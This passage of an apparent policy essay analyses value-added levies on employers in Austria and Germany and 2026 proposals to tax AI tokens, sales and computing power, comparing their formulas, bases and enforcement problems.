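Germany and Austria pay for most of their social insurance with contributions on wages, which workers and employers share. Scherf, in *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung*, traces the first complaints about the employers' part to small German firms, which argued around 1960 that a charge on wages favored larger competitors with more machinery. The federal government decided in 1965 to keep wages as the base, partly because it was unclear whether small firms would gain from a change. Herbert Ehrenberg, the Social Democratic labor minister, reopened the debate in 1979, when the main worries were unemployment and the future cost of pensions.

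Austria's social minister, Alfred Dallinger, took up the idea in 1983. In both countries, wages had begun to fall as a share of national income, and supporters feared that contributions on wages would eventually raise too little. The most thorough account comes from Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung*. Under a *Wertschöpfungsabgabe*, or value-added levy, an employer would pay:

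levy = *t* × (wages + depreciation + profits + interest and rent)

The sum in brackets is gross value added, apart from some minor taxes. Net value added excludes depreciation. Most Austrian plans used the gross figure and set the rate *t* so that employers as a whole would pay the same as before. Workers' own contributions would remain a share of their wages, so their benefits would stay linked to their pay.

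| Employer contribution replaced | Rate on wages | Rate on gross value added for the same revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pension insurance (1976 figures) | 8.75% | 4.75% |
| Family benefits fund (1997 study) | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Health insurance (2003 figures) | 3.65% | 1.8% or 2.6%, depending on the accounting method |
| All employer contributions and payroll taxes (2005 figures) | 29.3% | 11.6% |

The levy would therefore have raised no extra money at first. Supporters expected it to raise more later, if value added grew faster than wages. Schratzenstaller and colleagues cite a calculation for 2000 to 2005, when value added in Austria's private sector grew by 23 percent and wages by 16 percent. A levy introduced in 2000 would have raised €900 million more than the wage-based charges. But the advantage lasts only as long as the wage share keeps falling, and five years is too short a period to predict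 that it will.

Dallinger never presented a detailed plan, which made it easier for opponents to define the levy themselves. They called it a *Maschinensteuer*, or machine tax, and called Dallinger a machine-breaker, according to the Austrian periodical Quart (2016), although he wanted to raise the same amount of money from a different source. *Wertschöpfungsbezogene Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Pensionsversicherung*, a review of a study that Dallinger's ministry commissioned, also blames the label for pushing the proposal aside. The proposal probably also suffered because total revenue was fixed, so every schilling that one employer saved would have been charged to another. The likely losers included energy companies, which could predict that they would pay more.

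### Three formulas

The Austrian plans taxed all value added, including wages. A levy can instead tax only the value added that remains after wages, or only firms whose wages fall below some norm. A 1940 American bill apparently combined the two. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming proposed a "labor differential tax" on a firm's gross income minus wages and materials, according to *Men and Machines* (1940), in which New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age summarized an American editorial. The tax was supposed to charge employers who used machines more than average and benefit those who used more labor than average.

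*Bruckart's Washington Digest*, a newspaper column hostile to the bill, adds that employers who used the most hand labor would have received a tax credit. Bruckart objected that officials would face the "superhuman task" of deciding which machines saved labor, but the reported formula needed only the firm's accounts. Senator Norris of Nebraska raised a more relevant objection, that the tax would discourage inventors. Congress never passed the bill. Five years earlier, a witness at the congressional hearings on the *Economic Security Act* had proposed the opposite method, a tax on the price of every machine, which officials would track by serial number.

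With *V* as value added, *W* as wages, *t* as the tax rate and *n* as the normal wage share, the three formulas are:

full levy = *tV*

residual levy = *t*(*V* − *W*)

shortfall surcharge = *t*(*nV* − *W*), charged only if *W* is less than *nV*

The table below shows how much a worker or machine must add to the firm's output, after subtracting the cost of materials, to be worth paying for. It uses a rate of 10 percent and a norm of 60 percent. The yearly cost of a machine includes depreciation and the normal return investors expect.

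| Formula | Output needed from $100 of wages | Output needed from $100 of yearly machine costs |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $100 |
| Full levy | $111 | $111 |
| Residual levy | $100 | $111 |
| Shortfall surcharge, firm below the norm | $96 | $106 |
| Shortfall surcharge, firm above the norm | $100 | $100 |

A full levy raises the cost of workers and machines equally, so it discourages automation only compared with the payroll charge it replaces. At the Austrian pension rates, the total cost of paying $100 in wages would have fallen from $108.75 to about $105, and the cost of $100 worth of machine services would have risen to the same amount. The levy fits the aim of removing a bias from the tax system, but it doesn't charge firms for displacing workers.

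The residual levy makes investment more expensive but not hiring. The shortfall surcharge subsidizes hiring at firms below the norm, because each extra dollar of wages reduces the shortfall, but it has no effect on firms well above the norm. An insurer that pays 80 percent of its value added in wages could automate until that share fell to 60 percent before it owed anything. O'Mahoney's credit would have given such firms a reason to keep their workers, but the government would have had to pay for it.

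These results also depend on whether firms can deduct depreciation. Suppose a machine costs $100 a year, of which $70 is deductible depreciation. Under a full levy, the machine then needs to produce only about $103 to cover its cost, while workers paid $100 must still produce $111. For this reason, some supporters of the Austrian levy insist on taxing gross value added. A residual levy that let firms deduct the whole price of a machine at once would no longer discourage ordinary investment. It would tax only returns above the normal level, so it would suit redistribution but would not steer firms away from automation.

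### What a low wage share can mean

Measuring value added does not require classifying machines, but a residual levy or shortfall surcharge works as an automation tax only if a low wage share is a sign of automation. Suppose the table workshop sells each table for $100 and spends $25 of that on materials and $60 on wages. The remaining $15 covers its existing equipment, premises and profit.

| What the workshop does | Price | Wages | Value added | Wage share |
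|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no new machine | $100 | $60 | $75 | 80% |
| Buys the $2 machine and cuts its price | $90 | $48 | $65 | 74% |
| Buys the $2 machine and keeps its price | $100 | $48 | $75 | 64% |
| Buys the $11 machine and cuts its price | $99 | $48 | $74 | 65% |
| Buys no machine, but raises its price when a rival closes | $117 | $60 | $92 | 65% |

With a norm of 70 percent and a rate of 10 percent, the workshop that only raised its price would owe 44 cents per table. The one with the so-so machine would owe 38 cents, and the one that bought the $2 machine and passed on the savings would owe nothing. Exempting the last workshop is welcome, since lower prices increase sales and so help keep people employed. But the surcharge applies both to the workshop that replaced its cutters and to the one that raised its price because it lacked a competitor. Land and patents cause the same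 problem. A hotel that owns a valuable site can have a low wage share without having replaced any workers.

Differences between industries are larger still. In all the Austrian estimates that Schratzenstaller and colleagues compare, manufacturing would have paid less under a full levy and energy companies more. Manufacturers own a lot of equipment, but they also employ a lot of people. *Wertschöpfungsabgabe als Alternative zu lohnbezogenen Dienstgeberbeiträgen zum Familienlastenausgleichsfonds* (Breuss, Schebeck and Walterskirchen) lists mechanical engineering among the industries that would have paid less.

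The energy industry's charges would have risen from 6.8 to 11.6 percent of its value added in 2005. At the old combined rate of 29.3 percent, charges of 6.8 percent imply that the pay subject to contributions was less than a quarter of the industry's value added. Power stations and grids are expensive and need few people to run them, as was the case long before robots became a concern.

A legislature could avoid charging every power company by setting a separate norm for each industry. But if all insurers replaced their clerks at the same pace, the industry's average wage share would fall too, and none would owe the surcharge. Abbott and Bogenschneider's tax on firms with unusually high profits for their industry has the same weakness. Fixing each norm at its level in some past year would solve this, but the tax office would then treat any later rise in land prices or market power as automation.

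Wages can also be misleading in family businesses. A baker who works sixty hours a week in her own shop may pay herself no wage, so her income counts as profit. If she has no employees, her wage share is zero, the same as a fully automated factory's. Schratzenstaller and colleagues expect much higher charges for small firms that rely on the work of owners and their relatives, and suggest allowances or lower rates for them. Such rules would raise the imputed-wage problem again, because the tax office would have to decide how much of an owner's profit is really pay.

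### Rented machines and foreign software

Under a levy based on value added, lawmakers have to classify payments instead of machines. If the workshop rents the $11 machine instead of buying it, the rent counts as a purchase from another firm. The workshop's value added then falls from $74 to $63 per table, and its wage share rises from 65 to 76 percent, although the same machine does the same work. Lawmakers could add the rent back to value added, and Germany's local business tax already does something similar with financing costs. Schratzenstaller and colleagues list leasing fees, licenses and contracts for capital-heavy services among the payments that lawmakers would have to classify.

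The levy can collect from the machine's owner instead if the owner is in the same country, but that part of the base disappears if the owner is abroad. Suppose an insurer has $100 million of value added, of which $60 million is wages, and replaces $20 million of clerks' pay with a $15 million AI service from a foreign company. Its value added drops to $85 million. A full levy would collect 15 percent less from the insurer, while a payroll charge would collect a third less. The residual base would grow from $40 million to $45 million, but only because the insurer kept the $5 million savings as profit.

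Measuring value added leaves some room for dispute. Officials can subtract purchases from output or add up wages, profits and the other components. Both methods should give the same total, but the estimates for Austrian health insurance produced rates of 1.8 and 2.6 percent. Banks would need special rules because a surplus of interest income can make their value added negative. Companies would also have to wait until the end of the year to calculate the levy, whereas they know their wage bill every month.

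The subtraction method has a legal drawback in the European Union, which forbids member states to add a second tax with the character of a value-added tax. The European Court of Justice upheld Italy's regional business tax, which falls on net value added, because it found that the tax was not proportional to the prices of goods and services and that companies did not pass it on to customers as they typically would a value-added tax. A similar Austrian levy would probably be lawful, although Schratzenstaller and colleagues describe the ruling as disputed.

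### Effects on jobs and investment

The main economic objection is that the levy would reduce investment. A gross levy charges companies for the depreciation of their domestic plant, so it works much like an additional wealth tax on factories that exempts financial assets. Companies can respond by investing less or by building abroad. Workers can't leave as easily, and Schratzenstaller and colleagues expect them to bear much of an employer charge in the long run through lower pay. If companies instead raised their prices, the levy would hit poorer households hardest, because they spend a larger share of their income. Foreign competition makes it harder to raise prices in a small country such as Austria.

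Supporters reply that the existing contributions already distort the choice between workers and machines, and that a gross levy only taxes both at the same rate. This argument holds if the contributions are simply a tax on labor, but it is weaker if workers regard them as a form of deferred pay because they earn a pension. The levy would then replace deferred pay with a real tax on capital. Pension contributions are closer to deferred pay than contributions to a family benefits fund are, which may explain why later Austrian proposals concentrated on the fund.

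A better argument for the levy is that it would reduce the cost of employing people on low and middle wages more than that of employing high earners. Austrian employers owe contributions only up to a ceiling on each person's pay, and the levy would have no ceiling. Employers probably also respond more to costs when they hire for lower-paid jobs. However, the benefit would come partly from removing the ceiling and partly from counting capital, and a government could remove the ceiling without counting capital.

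Estimates of the effect on employment differ even in direction. Schratzenstaller and colleagues report that a German model from 1985 predicted long-run losses, while a study from 2000 tended to find gains. Breuss and colleagues expected somewhat faster job growth in labor-intensive firms. The Austrian economist Rossmann calculated in 1986 that replacing an 11.35 percent charge on wages with a 7.4 percent levy would change relative costs too little to have much effect on how firms produce. Schratzenstaller and colleagues consider gains likely in the short run, but conclude that slower investment could later cancel or outweigh them. These are forecasts for a levy that neither Germany nor Austria introduced, so they are much weaker evidence than the Korean studies of firms that lost a tax credit.

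### Revivals since 2016

Austria's chancellor, Christian Kern, revived the idea in 2016 and warned that the questions behind it were "explosive" for society, as the pro-levy website Kontrast reported. Supporters of this modest version wanted to try it only for the family benefits fund and to base it on net value added, which left depreciation untaxed and made the levy harder to call a "machine tax". Berger, Strohner and Thomas (2017) opposed it in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand*, arguing that it would slow investment and reduce prosperity in a country where taxes and contributions already took 43.4 percent of national output.

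At about the same time, Germany's labor ministry commissioned a study by the same researchers, which reached the same mixed conclusion as their Austrian article. In September 2025 the ministry told the German parliament's research service that it knew of no important findings since then, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025). The service also summarizes a simulation by Huchzermeier and Rürup, who found that switching to gross value added could benefit the economy and proposed it as an option if digital technology caused large job losses. The Swiss government had considered the effects of robots on social insurance and seen no need to act. If money ran short, it preferred to tax consumption and existing kinds of income before creating a new levy.

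AI has given the proposal new supporters. In August 2026, MLP (2026), a German financial services company, argued that employment might change so much that wages alone could no longer support social insurance. It accepted that officials could hardly define and value individual AI applications for a tax, so it recommended cautiously broadening the contribution base toward companies' value added, without increasing total revenue. This is close to Dallinger's plan and has the same limitation, since a levy set to raise the same total as before cannot fill an existing budget gap.

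Germany's gap comes largely from aging. The country's council of economic advisers, the Sachverständigenrat (2026), projects that combined social insurance contributions will rise from 42.3 percent of covered pay in 2026 to 49.7 percent in 2040 as beneficiaries become more numerous and contributors fewer. A levy on value added would spread that cost more widely, but Germany would still have more pensions to pay, even if AI displaced no workers.

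In February 2026, the Social Democrats, Ehrenberg's party, proposed financing health and long-term care insurance partly from rents and investment income (Fiedler, 2026, *SPD-Vorstoß zur Gesundheitsabgabe erntet Kritik*). That plan would charge the people who receive capital income, whereas a value-added levy charges the company before it pays them. In Austria, the *Novelle zum Familienlastenausgleichsgesetz 1967 BBG 2027-2028* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2026), a draft amendment to the law on the family benefits fund, identifies high non-wage labor costs as a problem for business. This was also a central complaint of those who wanted to move the fund to value added.

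A German levy would now face fewer constitutional obstacles than in Ehrenberg's time, when several legal scholars argued that parliament had no constitutional power to introduce one. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (2025) considers that view probably outdated. In 1987 the Constitutional Court upheld a social insurance charge on businesses that market artists' work, and interpreted parliament's power over social insurance broadly. Parliament could probably even charge companies without employees if it had a good reason, such as preventing unfair competition. However, the court has never ruled on a levy covering every industry.

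The service sees a remaining risk for the workers the levy is meant to help. German courts protect pension claims as property, partly because they treat the employer's contribution as something the worker has earned. A levy on the company's value added would not be tied to any particular worker, so replacing the employer's contribution with it would probably weaken that protection.

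## The 2026 token tax bill in the US Congress

A levy on value added loses part of its base when a firm rents AI from a foreign company to do its employees' work. A government could instead tax the AI service. AI companies already measure use in tokens, the units of data that their models process, so that they can charge their largest customers. On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The bill would tax token use and set up an agency in the Department of Labor to create jobs.

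### What the bill would tax

The tax would apply to companies that develop large foundation models, sell access to them or modify them, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that can support many different products. Each year, a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

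token amount = 2% × fair market value of the tokens it processed

sales amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + covered transactions with related companies)

For ordinary sales, this "token tax" works as a 3 percent tax on revenue. A company that sells $100 million of tokens at market prices has a token amount of $2 million and a sales amount of $3 million, and it owes the larger of the two. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, which could happen if the company gives much of its AI away. If its free and paying users together consumed tokens worth $400 million, and its AI revenue was $100 million, it would owe $8 million.

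The sponsors describe the token amount more narrowly than PRIA does. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) bases it on the value of the tokens that companies sell, whereas PRIA refers to the tokens they process. Under PRIA's wording, a company would also owe tax on free use and on its own staff's use of AI. If only sold tokens counted, the token amount would seldom exceed the sales amount.

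In an interview in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar said the bill uses two measures so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token. Taxing tokens by value already prevents most of that. A company that packs twice as much text into each token will sell half as many at about twice the price, so their total value stays about the same. The two measures are more useful against misleading prices. If a company sells AI cheaply to attract customers, or includes it free with another product, its sales amount falls but its token amount may not.

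A provider owes the same 3 percent whether its customer is an insurer or a student, although PRIA notes that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. The tax rates of 2 and 3 percent both rise if U-4, a measure of unemployment, goes above 5 percent. U-4 counts people without work who are looking for it and those who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the new Work Protection Administration. The agency would award grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for job training each year. The grants could pay only for jobs whose main duties a natural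 person performs, which is a more explicit distinction between human and machine work than the bill makes in the tax itself.

At the starting rates, the tax would raise $3 billion on every $100 billion of AI sales, enough to pay for 40,000 jobs if each job cost $75,000 with benefits. It would do little to replace payroll taxes, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Raising even 1 percent of that amount would require $600 billion of AI sales a year.

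### What changed after Casar's op-ed

Casar (2026) described an earlier version of the plan in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, published in the American Prospect on 28 May. He proposed measuring both the number of tokens and the computing power that companies use to train and run their models. The bill replaced computing power with sales revenue, which already appears in a company's accounts.

The op-ed also called for a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. Neither the sponsors' summary nor PRIA's includes this higher rate. To apply it, providers would have to determine the size of every customer, and a large company could avoid it by buying through small resellers.

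Casar had also wanted to adjust the rate the way the government adjusts the fee for the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for low-income households. That fee changes every quarter to cover the fund's expenses. The bill ties the rate to unemployment instead, so the revenue may be more or less than the jobs program needs. If unemployment rose during an ordinary recession and companies cut their spending on AI, the higher rate would apply to a smaller base.

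The bill kept the op-ed's principle that AI companies should pay even if they make no profit. Ramzanali, who publicly supports the bill, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. A higher profit tax would raise nothing from these companies while they are losing money, even if their customers were already laying off workers.

### A surcharge to match payroll taxes

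In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a simpler charge that his own company would be willing to pay. The leading AI companies would collect a 10 percent surcharge on their customers' token charges. The money would go into a fund that Congress could use only to support displaced workers. Congress would decide later what form that support should take because, he argues, nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs or when.

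He chose 10 percent because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65 percent, and unemployment insurance taxes bring the total closer to 10 percent for some employers. An insurer that replaced clerks earning a total of $20 million a year with a $15 million AI service would save about $1.53 million in Social Security and Medicare taxes and pay a $1.5 million surcharge. Under Casar's bill, the AI company would owe $450,000 on the same sale and might pass some or all of it on to the insurer.

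The close match depends on the price of the AI. If the same service cost $3 million, the surcharge would raise only $300,000, although just as many clerks had lost their jobs. This matters if the tax is meant to replace lost revenue, but it matters less if the tax is meant to remove a bias from the tax code, because equal percentage charges on wages and AI leave whichever was cheaper before tax still cheaper after it. Weinberg's surcharge comes closer to this equal treatment than Casar's 3 percent.

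However, the surcharge would favor other machines over AI. An insurer that processed simple claims with conventional rule-based software, which uses no tokens, would pay no surcharge on it, even if the software replaced the same clerks.

### What counts as a token

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right think tank American Action Forum, doubts that a token can be defined clearly enough to tax. In the Bloomberg Government article, which predates the bill, he asked how anyone could "identify one token in a digital world" where companies can divide and rearrange data without limit. He warned that lawmakers are in trouble if they can't identify the tax base.

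He is right that a token has no fixed size. Each AI model uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same sentence differently. The count also depends on the language. A 1,000-word letter might come to 1,300 tokens in one model and 1,600 in another, so with a fixed charge per token, the tax on the letter would be 23 percent higher for the second model even if both did the job equally well.

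Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, often without showing it to the customer. A 200-token reply to a policyholder could follow 100 tokens of hidden reasoning or 10,000. The extra reasoning costs the provider money, but it doesn't mean the reply replaced more of a clerk's time.

A token billed on an invoice may not correspond to a piece of text. TaxProf Blog describes AI products whose "tokens" depend on the size of the request, the computing power it needed and the length of the answer. Other providers sell unlimited access for a flat fee. According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition is broad enough to cover images and sound as well as text, but it doesn't make the units equal.

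Holtz-Eakin's objection is therefore strongest against a charge per token and much weaker against the bill, which taxes value or revenue. Officials can establish that a customer paid $15 million for AI without counting tokens. But they would still have to decide which payments are for AI. If an office software package costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, its maker could attribute $2 or $15 of the price to the assistant. The bill's token amount would help only if officials could agree on what those tokens were worth.

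### Metering and auditing

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for checking AI companies' records. It proposes taxing a percentage of what the provider bills for tokens. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would owe the tax, and they would pay it in the country where the customer used the tokens rather than where the data center is. A country without AI companies could therefore collect it.

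Their adversary is an AI company that bills customers for one number of tokens and reports a smaller number to the government. It could split the same text in several valid ways, hide some of the reasoning, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it advertised. The researchers want cloud companies, which own the computers that run the models, to check the reports in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without examining the inside of the model.
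2. If that fails, officials charge a norm rate based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. Norway has used a similar approach to taxing oil.
3. If the norm rate fails too, the AI company must show auditors how its model generated the text.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems in the log checks and norm rates. Until they do, auditors would need to inspect the models' internals, which AI companies would resist because the details are trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues suggest watermarks that certify token counts, and secure hardware that records the count as the model runs.

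A norm rate would also make some honest companies overpay. If the average request used 2,000 tokens, a provider whose model solved the same problems in 500 could owe tax on four times its actual use. A cloud company's check loses much of its value when the company also owns the model, as Google does, because it would be checking its own reports. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a combined company.

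A tax on billed cost does not need most of these measures. A business customer keeps its invoices because it deducts AI spending from its taxable profit, and a tax office can compare them with the provider's reported sales. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses, so the taxed customers would be the ones who don't file invoices. Officials could still check card payments and company accounts, as they do for other retail sales. Token counts would matter mainly for free services, flat subscriptions and any charge fixed per token.

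### A charge per token or a share of the price

The California politician Tom Steyer proposed a fixed charge in his campaign for governor. According to Bloomberg Government, large AI companies would have paid "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they processed, but he didn't say what fraction. It would have to be tiny, because at a price of $20 per million tokens, one token costs two thousandths of a cent. A charge of a tenth of a cent per token would raise the price of a million tokens from $20 to $1,020.

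Even a much lower charge would affect models very differently. The table compares a fixed charge of $1 per million tokens with Weinberg's 10 percent surcharge:

| Price per million tokens | Price with fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | Price with 10% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $21 | 5% | $22 |
| $2 | $3 | 50% | $2.20 |
| $0.20 | $1.20 | 500% | $0.22 |

A fixed charge per token would raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage, giving customers a reason to switch to expensive ones. Its effective rate would also rise as token prices fell. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported the objection that token prices had fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. That would be a 40,000-fold fall in total, which probably describes the cost of matching an old model's performance, not what customers paid for the newest models. But even a much slower fall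 would make a fixed charge prohibitive unless Congress kept reducing it.

The main reason to prefer a percentage charge is that it adjusts automatically, but its revenue falls with the price even when the AI does the same work. Irwin and colleagues overlook this when they compare a token tax with a tax on computing power. They imagine a model that needs half as much computation to write the same 1,000 tokens of code, and argue that a computing tax would fall by half while a token tax stayed the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the percentage tax they propose would also fall by half if competition made the provider pass the savings on to its customers.

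### Firms that run their own models

A company can avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without paying for each use. If the insurer ran one on its own servers, it would still replace its clerks, but it would buy no AI, so Weinberg's surcharge would have no token bill to apply to.

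Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the sponsors' summary. The value of each token would be fairly easy to estimate because cloud companies often sell access to the same open-weight models. But the number of tokens would have to come from the deploying company's logs, and only that company would know why it had installed the model.

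The workforce-cost condition is the only part of the tax meant to separate replacing workers from helping them, and its meaning is unclear. Suppose the insurer uses AI to handle 40 percent more claims with the same clerks. Its labor cost per claim has fallen, but its payroll hasn't. If the law measures cost per claim, the insurer owes tax even though nobody lost a job. If it measures total payroll, the insurer could argue that falling sales caused any later cuts, as employers could under the layoff taxes described earlier.

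The condition also makes the tax depend on how the insurer obtains its AI. If the insurer rents a model to help its clerks, the provider owes tax on the sale, but nobody owes tax if the insurer runs an open-weight model for the same purpose. At 3 percent, this difference is small compared with the expense of servers and the skilled staff to run them. It would matter more if unemployment pushed the rate up.

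Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosting as an unsolved problem. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, as well as hardware that reports how owners use them. A register could show that the insurer owned 200 such chips, but not whether the chips were processing claims that clerks used to handle or helping investigators detect fraud.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Tokens measure the quantity of AI use, not its effect on workers. A chatbot might handle a refund in 2,000 tokens and save a clerk ten minutes. An AI coding assistant might read 200,000 tokens of code to help an engineer find a fault, and the employer might then hire more engineers. With a fixed charge per token, the tax on the coding assistant's task would be 100 times the tax on the refund. A tax set as a percentage of the price would also be higher for the coding assistant's task unless its tokens were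 far cheaper.

Most of the proposals therefore base the tax on some other fact about the sale, or do not try to separate AI use that replaces labor from use that augments it. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, would tax only commercial use of AI and spend the money on apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

| Proposal | What it charges | Treatment of businesses and individuals | Test for replacing workers |
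|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's op-ed | Tokens and computing power | Higher rate for big corporations | None |
| Casar's bill | The larger of 2% of token value and 3% of AI sales | Same rate | Only for companies that run open-weight models |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | No difference specified | None |
| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of billed tokens | Businesses exempt | None |
| Steyer | A fraction of a cent per unit of data | Large corporate use only | None |
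| McMorrow | Tokens | Commercial use only | None |

Taxing commercial use at least excludes people who use AI at home, where it rarely replaces an employee. The customer's size is a worse indicator of whether AI replaces workers. A hospital group with 50,000 employees might buy AI to help its nurses and pay the higher rate that Casar proposed in May, while a new insurer with ten employees that uses AI instead of claims clerks would pay the lower rate.

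Irwin and colleagues make the opposite choice from Steyer and McMorrow. They follow Korinek and Lockwood in applying token taxes to final users, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A student who used a chatbot for an essay would pay tax, while an insurer that used the same model to replace its clerks would not. This can be a sensible way to raise revenue, but it exempts almost all the uses in which AI replaces paid workers.

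Ramzanali's list of 34 AI taxes places token taxes under taxes on AI companies and products. It places robot and layoff taxes in a separate group, automation taxes, which employers would pay. This classification describes the bill more accurately than its sponsors' claim that the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job, because most of the tax would apply whether or not the customer automates anything.

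### Objections and replies

Holtz-Eakin also considers a special AI tax unnecessary. He argues that AI may change how people earn money, but that governments can still tax income and consumption. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replies that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies, so governments need something new. His argument supports a tax on sales or on company shares, but it isn't a reason to charge the tax per token. He has suggested that AI companies could pay a tax on shares by handing over shares instead of cash.

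Some critics doubt that the job losses will be large enough to justify the tax. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, answers that the tax will raise little money if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong. This is only partly true, because the 3 percent rate applies even at full employment. If AI sold well because it made workers more productive, the tax could raise a lot.

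Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax falls on all users, productive and wasteful. Casar accepts that it might slow the adoption of AI and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. At the starting rate of 3 percent, the delay would be short. The tax would stop an employer from replacing a $50,000 clerk only if the AI cost more than about $48,500 a year before tax. The tax would therefore stop only so-so automation, but it would also apply to AI that made the clerk more valuable.

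In June, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued against taxing AI. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," he told Roll Call, and he warned that development would move elsewhere, including to China. Casar replies that he doesn't want Chinese and American workers to lose out in a race that only the very wealthy win. He doesn't address the more practical worry, which The AI Daily Brief also reported, that American companies would buy their AI from foreign providers to avoid the tax. Taxing tokens where customers use them, as Irwin and colleagues recommend, would in principle cover those purchases, but the tax would be difficult to collect from a provider with no American office.

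Economists also object that the tax falls on a business input. DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, asked Casar why he didn't raise corporate taxes instead. He replied that an AI tax "would grow as unemployment grows", whereas profits might have nothing to do with AI. He is right that profits are a poor measure of AI use. But AI sales also grow when hospitals and engineering firms buy tools that help their staff, so the tax would collect more from these purchases even if unemployment fell.

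## Taxes on computing power and the exemption of business inputs

Casar's bill taxes AI when a provider sells it. A compute tax applies a step earlier, to the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A tax office can find computing power more easily than an automated task, because computing needs chips, buildings and electricity. But firms buy nearly all of it as a business input, something they use to make other things, and most economists who study taxation think governments should not tax such purchases. If they are right, Congress should tax neither the AI that replaces a clerk nor the AI that helps one, and should tax only what households buy.

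### What a compute tax can count

Ramzanali lists ten ways to tax data centers and two ways to tax chips: a charge on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The chip taxes would be fairly easy to collect, since few companies make advanced chips, but the buyer would pay only once. The tax would be the same on a chip that processes insurance claims day and night for five years as on one that sits idle half the time. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht (2026) asks whether a chip that renders a video game should count along with one that trains a language model.

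Electricity consumption is a better measure of how heavily the chips are used. Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any data center with a capacity above 1 megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million. The tax on an AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling, would be about $120 a year, a tiny fraction of the chip's purchase price of perhaps $30,000. The bill divides the revenue equally among funds for land conservation, housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy technology, and sets none aside for displaced workers.

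Utilities already meter electricity, so the amount used is easy to establish. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that separating AI use from other uses is much harder. A search engine uses electricity to produce results, but people's searches also generate data that companies use to train AI models, so it is unclear whether that electricity should count as AI use. The Salinas bill avoids the question by taxing everything the data center does.

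Governments could also tax the calculations a company uses to train or run a model. Gordon and Patel object that a tax on training discourages the work that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A training tax also doesn't depend on what the model does later, so a company would owe the same for a model that replaced a million clerks as for one that replaced nobody, if both took the same number of calculations to train. Taxing the calculations used to run models is close to taxing tokens and has most of the same problems.

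| What the tax counts | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Video games, weather forecasting | How much each chip is used, and chips bought before the law |
| Data centers | Video streaming, search, file storage | Small server rooms and foreign data centers |
| Electricity | Everything else a data center runs | AI that replaces many workers with little power |
| Computation for training | Models that help workers | How employers later use the model |
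| Computation for running models | Scientific models, AI that helps workers | Machines that need little computation |

None of these taxes would collect much on the table workshop's cutting machine, which needs almost no computing power to replace its 20 cutters.

### Wyden's data center tax

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, made a more detailed proposal in August 2026. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would remove three tax breaks for new data centers and add an excise tax, a tax on a particular product or activity. In October, Wyden followed with bills to tax data centers and help displaced workers, according to Bramwell's *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (2026).

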